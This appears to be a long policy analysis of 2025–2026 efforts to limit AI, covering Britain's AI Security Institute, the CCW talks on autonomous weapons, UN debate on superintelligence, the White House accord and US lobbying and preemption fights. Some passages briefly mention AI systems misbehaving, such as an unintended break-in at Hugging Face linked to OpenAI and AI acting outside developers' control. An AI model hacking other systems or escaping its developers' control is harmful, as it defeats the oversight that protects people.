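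AISI will probably get more money. The November Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI and for protecting government, schools, hospitals and councils from cyberattacks, though the government did not say how much would go to AISI. AISI's present budget of $80 million already buys knowledge that few other governments have, but it is only about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised from investors in November.

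Supporters of the British approach can argue that the compact will need this knowledge, because governments cannot agree to check how developers manage risk until somebody works out what to measure and what an inspector needs to see. Technical evidence has changed negotiations before, as the mine-clearers' findings did in the talks on cluster munitions. AISI also works with the leading companies and the American government, which would be less willing to share models with a campaigner for strict limits.

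That access also constrains Britain, because supporting rules that Washington disliked could lose it some of the access that makes other governments listen to it. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said that AISI's special access to American models was partly why the government wanted to stay in step with the United States. He was criticising Burnham's decision not to join an initiative led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than 20 countries. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, likewise describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

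Critics want Britain to rely less on goodwill. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The LabourList contributor wanted AISI to become the regulator and enforce a ban on superintelligence. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, also argued for a ban and described Britain as uniquely placed to lead because it had held the first summit and founded AISI. Ough thought Britain needed its own open-weight models and far more data centres to gain influence. These might give Britain bargaining power, but they could also give its government a national champion to protect, as France has in Mistral.

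A narrow law would be an easier way for Britain to gain credibility. Parliament could require developers to report serious incidents and let AISI test frontier models before release. Companies that sell their best models in the EU already have to evaluate them and report serious incidents, so the extra work would be modest. The law would apply directly to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Companies might respond by releasing models later in Britain or sharing less than the law required, and the Trump administration might retaliate over trade. But Britain would then be asking other countries to accept something it had already accepted, as Canada did when it destroyed its landmine stockpile before the treaty was signed.

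No British law would change the American position. Hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, pointed out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. American officials still work with AISI on testing, and Burnham announced an alliance with the United States to protect critical infrastructure from AI. The United States may therefore accept shared tests and warnings about cyberattacks while refusing any limit on what its companies build.

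The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham could probably get American agreement only to a text as undemanding as the Bletchley Declaration. He could instead seek stricter rules with fewer countries. One senior figure told Politico that Britain needed something close to a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Such a group could set conditions for selling AI in its own markets, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a more capable model at home.

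## Small and middle states seeking limits on AI weapons and AI risks

Austria, Costa Rica and New Zealand each have one vote at the United Nations, the same as the United States, though they have no company at the frontier of AI and can't offer other governments a testing laboratory as Britain can. States like these have used their votes mainly to seek a treaty on autonomous weapons, and have won far wider support for it than anyone has won for limits on superintelligence.

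Small and middle states usually start with a core group of a few governments that agree on an aim and share the work of recruiting others. Regional conferences let foreign ministries with only one or two disarmament officials settle on a common position before they negotiate with the great powers. The core group also puts resolutions to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and circulates draft texts so that later talks begin from its wording. Nonprofits provide legal research, track each government's position and lobby their own governments. Canada and Norway worked in much the same way on landmines and cluster munitions.

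### Eight years of talks without a mandate

Human Rights Watch and other nonprofits launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. That November, the members of the CCW agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. Five years later, Sweijs and Romansky credited it with little else.

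Since 2021 the Red Cross has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough and on those designed or used to attack people, with restrictions on the rest. The campaign now called Stop Killer Robots wants much the same. A ship could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, for example, subject to limits on how the crew used it. This makes the proposal easier for navies to accept than a complete ban.

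The CCW holds a review conference every five years. At the December 2021 conference, most members wanted to negotiate new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations, and lists 40 countries that had called for a treaty by then. The conference gave the experts ten more days of meetings and told them to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

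### Regional conferences and General Assembly votes

Supporters of a treaty also began to work outside the CCW. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a conference at which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration in Trinidad that September. The Philippines held a meeting for Asia and the Pacific in December, and Sierra Leone hosted West African states in April 2024. Later that month, Austria hosted 144 states in Vienna. Several participating countries did not belong to the CCW and so had no say in its decisions.

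Austria also took the issue to the General Assembly, with a resolution every year from 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Year | Main request | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
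| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to negotiations | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | Negotiations | 163, 5, 9 | Normally follows in December |

Austria kept its majority while asking for more each year, which is a considerable diplomatic success. But it lost the support of the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution and against those of 2025 and 2026. Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against the 2026 resolution. India, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, did not. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quotes the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde on China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

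The 163 supporters are 84 per cent of the UN's members. The Red Cross counts more than 120 states that support a treaty. Both figures are far above the one-third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms begin to spread quickly, yet the main producers have not followed. But the votes are a poor test of that hypothesis, because a country with no autonomous weapons gives up nothing by voting for talks about them. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 are not members and could not vote for the same thing in Geneva.

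Some middle powers preferred voluntary rules. The Netherlands and South Korea held summits on "responsible" military AI in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Sweijs and Romansky report that critics faulted the Hague summit's call to action for not defining "responsible".

### The experts' text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW gave its experts a three-year mandate, their longest yet, to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. They were to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. Diplomacy in the CCW was barely functioning by then. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes.

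Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as governments proposed changes. The experts adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It requires enough human judgement and control for armies to comply with the laws of war. It also requires that users be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances, and sets out ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

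The experts also agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, describes it as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Many drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If an operator has already chosen its target, such a drone would probably fall outside this description. A treaty based on the description could therefore fail to cover much of the AI now used in war.

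At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria said the agreed text was "quite below our expectations" because a few delegations had demanded deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* also shows that the governments still disagreed widely. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol to the CCW. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought autonomous weapons could make war less harmful, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Britain praised the text and the CCW but did not ask for binding rules.

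### The review conference in Geneva

Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to stop machines from killing without human control or accountability. Nonprofits wanted the negotiations to take one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

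Several countries with arms industries also supported a treaty. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists France, Germany and Italy among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. About 100 states supported binding rules in general. The United States proposed non-binding guidelines and wanted five years to write them.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning. The Straits Times says it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and nonprofits, take part in the debate. IBTimes UK says instead that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end, and that no other state supported the demand. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. The dispute forced delegates to hold most of the week's talks informally behind closed doors. This especially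 hurt the campaign, because it relies on publicising what each government says.

Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that the talks ran past Friday's deadline. A draft from that night would have started negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mostly have restated how existing law applied to autonomous weapons, while allowing governments to add rules later.

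One diplomat said only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. His suspicion is plausible, because under consensus rules a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it. But the talks were private, so it is hard to check.

### What the two-year mandate promises

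The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Its members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts may recommend making the instrument either a binding protocol or something voluntary.

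The main advance on the 2021 mandate is that governments now expect the experts to produce an instrument, whereas before they asked only for "possible measures". The September text also gives the experts a shared starting point. But any of the 128 members can still reject the result in 2028, and the mandate does not oblige them to stop developing or using autonomous weapons in the meantime. Some descriptions of the new mandate use the word "elaborate", but this is little reason for encouragement because the word also appeared in 2021.

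Officials nevertheless called the outcome a significant achievement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, though the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

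Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay would put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark complained in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that states had decided it was enough to talk "for the 14th year". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity but was somewhat encouraged by the number of states that wanted to negotiate. It also argued in Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) that AI's growing ability to act outside its developers' control made limits on weapons more urgent. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the case to the UN Security Council on 24 November.

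Delay could lead to more deaths and make a treaty harder to get. When the campaign began, hardly any soldiers relied on autonomous weapons, as was the case with blinding lasers in 1995. Armies are now much closer to depending on autonomous weapons. Experts cited by IBTimes UK saw no evidence that anyone had yet used a fully autonomous lethal weapon, while some activists say armies have used them in a few cases. But Mother Jones reports that drone strikes, some by semi-autonomous drones, caused more than 80 per cent of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026. An army that has built its tactics around such drones will probably try harder to keep them, as many armies did with landmines.

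Some observers now want governments to consider a treaty process outside the CCW.

### The Holy See's argument

The Holy See is a party to the CCW, so Russia's objection to observers did not apply to it. On 19 November it submitted a position paper asking for a binding agreement and, until governments reached one, a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. RIIAL's *Santa Sede* reports that the Holy See also wanted a clear ban on systems that select people as targets.

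The paper followed months of papal pressure. In his first encyclical, in May, Pope Leo XIV wrote that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". According to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), he said on 30 October that AI must be "disarmed".

Most diplomats ask whether a machine can obey the laws of war, for instance by telling a soldier from a civilian. If engineers one day built machines that made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, Russia's claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians would be much stronger. The Holy See argued that the laws of war do not settle whether people may hand a decision to kill to a machine. In its view, a machine can calculate but cannot judge, because judgement requires a conscience and the ability to recognise others as people.

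This argument does not depend on how well the technology works, so it would still hold if the technology improved, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that puts winning a war first. Military planners may take more notice of the paper's practical point about speed. An officer who has two seconds to approve each strike is only nominally in control, so a rule that only requires human approval would achieve little.

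### Superintelligence at the UN

World leaders discussed a wider danger when the General Assembly opened in September 2026. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI. In his farewell address the next day, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland also wanted stronger controls, while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that governments should cooperate on testing and incident disclosure.

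Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, but wanted each country to act for itself. He proposed that governments license AI systems before companies develop and release them, and make companies liable for harm. He also wanted governments to halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement, and close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements. A country with no frontier developer would have no such work to halt, but it could still restrict access to its market.

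Twenty-two countries is far fewer than the 163 that supported talks on autonomous weapons. The weapons campaign has had thirteen years to recruit governments, while most diplomats have only recently begun to discuss superintelligence. Every country can also imagine an enemy's drones attacking its people, but many poorer countries worry more about getting too little AI than about someone building too much. They may see a limit proposed by rich countries as a way to keep them behind.

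The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance reflects this difference in priorities. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with the UN scientific panel, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. Governments and others are to meet every year, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027, to discuss subjects including access to AI and help for poorer countries as well as safety. The Dialogue covers only civilian uses of AI. Its co-chairs summarize each meeting without needing governments to agree on the text, so no state can block it. That makes the Dialogue useful for hearing from countries that other AI summits leave out, but it cannot create obligations.

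### Proposals for middle powers to act together

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued in Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should work together instead of each bargaining alone with a great power, and he mentioned AI as one area for this. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international council on technological stability in October.

The council's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 founded in 2009 to watch for risks to the world's banks. The board can't force a country to follow its recommendations, but governments have turned many of them into national rules because they feared another crisis and wanted access to one another's markets. An AI council could issue warnings and suggest standards in the same way. It would be much weaker without the United States and China, since most of the companies it would need to watch are there.

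In November 2025, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three co-authors made a more ambitious proposal in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. They suggested that middle powers sign an agreement against superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers, and restrict trade with countries that refused to join. Each new member would make staying out more expensive.

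Getting started is the hardest part of this plan. The first few members would lose trade with much larger economies, which would be barely affected. Governments that resent American pressure might still hesitate to start a trade war with their main ally over a danger that experts dispute. A few dozen Canadian legislators who support ControlAI have endorsed the less risky first step of asking Canada to negotiate a ban, but they can't commit the government to it.

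### The leverage these states hold

Small and middle states have used their votes fully. Those votes helped keep autonomous weapons on the agenda after the failure of 2021, and they show which governments are isolated, but they can't make a government disarm.

Small and middle states have more power over companies, because they control access to their markets. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. Italy acted over privacy, but a regulator could enforce a safety rule in the same way. The EU's AI Act already applies this kind of pressure to the most capable models across 27 countries. Such pressure works best on products that companies want to sell, and gives regulators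 little power over a model that a company keeps for its own research.

Small and middle states' strongest leverage is the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that goes with those chips. These three countries could in principle supply only developers that accepted safety inspections, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML needs American parts. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, but largely at the request of the United States, which wanted to hold back a rival. Even a complete embargo would take time to slow American companies, which could keep using the chips they already had.

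Data centres are a weaker bargaining tool, although they may become a better one if local opposition makes it harder to build in the United States. Norway, the Gulf states and Canada can offer electricity and land, and could require companies to let inspectors see what they train there. So far, host governments have mostly competed for these projects. A single country that imposed strict conditions would probably lose the data centre to a neighbour, so several hosts would first need to agree on the same terms.

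## Opponents of limits and how they resist

Antipreneurs, Bloomfield's term for those who defend the existing order against a proposed norm, usually have the easier task. Bloomfield argued that a challenger has to show that present practice is wrong and then that the new norm would work better. Antipreneurs can stop a campaign at either step, by dismissing the complaint as alarmist or, if that fails, by finding faults in an untried remedy.

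Habit and procedure also help opponents of limits. Bloomfield cited psychological research suggesting that most people prefer the existing arrangement unless it fails catastrophically. International bodies often require consensus or a very large majority for change, so even a weak state can block it. The International Whaling Commission, for example, sets quotas by a three-quarters vote. Opponents of whaling brought in enough new members to win a moratorium in 1982, and Japan has since needed three-quarters of the vote to lift it. By 2015 the commission had 89 members, split about evenly, so Japan would have needed roughly 89 new allies. Bloomfield put the number at 45, but that would give Japan only two-thirds of the vote.

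Bloomfield did not think these advantages were decisive, because a crisis can discredit the existing order. He also thought they mattered most where treaties or long practice supported that order. No treaty protects the freedom to build AI, but companies have for decades released software without asking permission. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Fast-tracking a bill this way normally requires every senator's consent, so one senator can block it, as one state can block a decision in the CCW.

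Some opponents of a limit accept its purpose. Bloomfield described a spectrum with outright resisters at one end and, next to them, "creative resisters", who concede a little to keep the rest. He took the term "creative resisters" from a study of finance after 2008, which described how some banks lobbied hard against reform while accounting firms and rating agencies promoted ethical investment products. Regulators adjusted the system without changing its basis. "Competitor entrepreneurs" want a new norm but disagree about its content. Narayanan and Kapoor are close to this group, because they want society to prepare for failures of AI but oppose strict limits on who may build it.

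### American policy from Paris to the "hoax"

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. At the Paris summit three weeks later, Vice-President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He added that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

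That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The same week, Trump offered to lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. The administration therefore objected much more to international authority over AI companies than to international cooperation that used their products.

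The White House was less consistent about testing at home. In May 2026 it drafted an order for voluntary government review of new models before release, then shelved it (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials were worried about national security, especially after Anthropic briefed them on its newest model. After another order in June, they negotiated voluntary standards with the companies. By July they were considering an independent regulator modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

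Trump himself was more dismissive, calling warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September. In a post on the 19th, he blamed his political opponents for public concern about AI and data centres. He promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Campaigners could respond by citing the companies' own admissions that their products had misbehaved. Nine days after Trump's post, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model because of safety concerns. Such statements made the risks harder to deny, and by the end of the month Trump had changed tactics.

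### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

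The signatories promised four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including controls to stop it hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

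Campaigners had asked for several of these measures, particularly outside evaluation. But none of the four layers requires a company to stop training a model or withhold it, whatever an auditor finds. The companies choose their auditors, and no court can enforce the promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". When asked why the rules were not tougher, he said the executives "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

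A voluntary commitment can weaken the case for a law, because legislators can say that companies are already acting. But campaigners can also hold companies to a public promise, as PauseAI did with the Seoul commitments. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line that advocates of legislation may find useful: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

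Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He said he simply thought it was the better term. But if officials use it for every chatbot, people who want to prohibit superintelligence will have to explain that they do not mean all AI.

### Existing law and the race with China

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, argues that lawmakers should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. On this view, laws against fraud, discrimination and hacking already cover much of what people fear. Advocates of limits reply that such laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, which is too late for a catastrophe. The laws are also poorly suited to the break-ins of 2026. The main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to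 have intended the attack on Hugging Face.

Existing law has been more useful than this reply suggests. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their security incidents and safeguards. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. But a subpoena only collects information, and a lawsuit may take years.

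Opponents of limits also say that restraint would let China win. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he signed the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place. The argument is fairly strong against a long pause by American companies alone, since Chinese developers are only months behind. It is much weaker against incident reporting, which would hardly slow anyone down.

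The administration's conduct also weakens the argument about winning. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced American chips to Chinese buyers, after Huang had lobbied for months for permission to sell them. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Defenders of the sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a government that believed second place was worthless would have good reason to keep those chips at home. Nvidia has an interest in selling to both sides, which here conflicts with the argument about winning.

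### Overriding the states

Because California, New York, Colorado and other states have passed AI laws while Congress has not, much of the industry wants preemption, meaning a federal law that would override the state laws. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

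The CCIA counts 131 AI bills enacted by states in 2025, but its complaint that state laws conflict is more convincing than that number. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that small companies bear the heaviest costs when states contradict one another, and that some may withdraw from certain states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do so.

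Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that Congress could learn from the different rules they tried. He would leave it to Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. In November the National Governors Association asked Congress for much the same division of work, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

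Once a state has passed an AI safety law, the usual roles are reversed. The industry has to persuade Congress to override the law, while the law's supporters only have to block the attempt. They did so twice in 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were seeking support for similar language. That attempt also failed.

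Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules already override state laws that conflict with them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

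Opponents' pressure can work without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to consumers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC thinks the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

The bipartisan draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia objected. Lori Trahan's November 2026 revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, making the federal law a minimum standard. This is close to the opposite of what the industry wanted.

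### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of raising a great deal of money, punishing a few prominent opponents and rewarding friends in both parties. Public First, a rival network, began a few months later. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and date from when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

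| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

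The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Estimates of total spending also differ, perhaps because the groups' own figures include state races and other costs. A tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) counts $79 million on races for Congress.

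Both networks spent most heavily on the June primary in New York's 12th district. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain a friendly vote. The campaign against Bores may still have frightened some politicians.

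In November, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. It was a very bad year for Republicans, including those backed by Public First, so her defeat is weak evidence that the money backfired.

Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote AI laws in their states, won House seats with Public First's help. Advocates now have experienced legislators in Congress, but they still need to pass a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network that wants no new rules can therefore lose most of its contested races and still have enough allies to block a bill.

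### Subpoenas and lawsuits

In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Musk over its plan to restructure, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy brought one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, one evening in August. OpenAI demanded, among other things, his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI that Encode supported and OpenAI had tried to weaken.

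OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding its critics. It was reasonable to ask this of the Future of Life Institute, which he had funded in the past. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side but said it took no money from him. Calvin saw no connection between the lawsuit and his messages about a state bill. Encode refused to hand over the messages, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to its objections.

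A subpoena can hurt a small organisation even if it never produces a document, because answering it takes lawyers and time. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover his group after it was subpoenaed. But the tactic embarrassed OpenAI when Calvin described it publicly in October 2025, after California had enacted SB 53. One of the company's senior staff also criticised the tactic.

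Companies that slow down can also face lawsuits. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit gives companies another reason to ask for an antitrust exemption before discussing pacing, and gives reluctant companies an excuse not to discuss it.

### The strongest arguments against limits

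Limits could lead to deaths by delaying useful technology. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". The claim is extreme, but the harm it describes is real. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1 per cent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A year's delay would then lead to about 600,000 deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.0075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would have to be about 0.4 points.

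Advocates think the reduction would be far larger than either figure, and most would let work on specialised medical systems continue. The dispute depends mainly on whether a delay would reduce the danger at all, which it might not if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on.

Opponents who warn of concentrated power worry about government abuse as well as big companies excluding small ones. A licensing agency would decide who may build the most capable systems, and a president could use it against companies he disliked. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use in 2026, the administration tried to exclude it from government work. Advocates can reply that power is already concentrated in a few companies, and that clear legal standards with appeals to a court would make abuse harder. Thresholds also spare small developers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers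 only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These replies are a good defence of testing and reporting rules, but a weaker defence of a licence that depends on an official's judgement.

Supporters of open models have formed a coalition. In October 2023 Mozilla organised a statement whose signers, including LeCun and Andrew Ng, argued that openness lets independent researchers find faults and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. That December, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance to promote open development. The coalition fears rules that open developers could not obey, such as a requirement to shut down a model, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

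Advocates answer that this makes a dangerous open model worse, because nobody can recall it and users can train away its safeguards. In a 2024 paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed asking how much risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and ordinary web searches. They found too little research to answer the question for most kinds of misuse. A sensible rule might therefore restrict release only for models that tests show to be dangerous, though it would still stop some open developers from publishing their best work.

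Opponents also warn against writing rules before there is enough evidence to base them on. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's testing bill in 2024, he objected that it judged models by their cost and size, without considering whether people used them in risky settings. He asked a group of experts for advice and a year later signed SB 53, which concentrates on disclosure and incident reporting. In September 2026 he signed two more laws, on certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors. Newsom is the clearest case of an opponent who accepted the goal but disputed the means. Advocates say there will never be enough evidence unless someone makes companies test their models and report what goes wrong, some of which Newsom's later laws do.

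### Who changed position in 2026

Several supporters of Leading the Future backed away after the Bores race. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, NDTV Profit reports, although Stan still lists him among the network's biggest donors. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Byron Donalds, whose campaign for governor of Florida had received over $2 million in advertising from the network, endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

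These people were probably responding to public anger more than to new arguments about risk. By election day, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

The administration softened its position slightly. Trump had called the warnings a hoax in September, but in October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Trump had still not accepted any binding limit.

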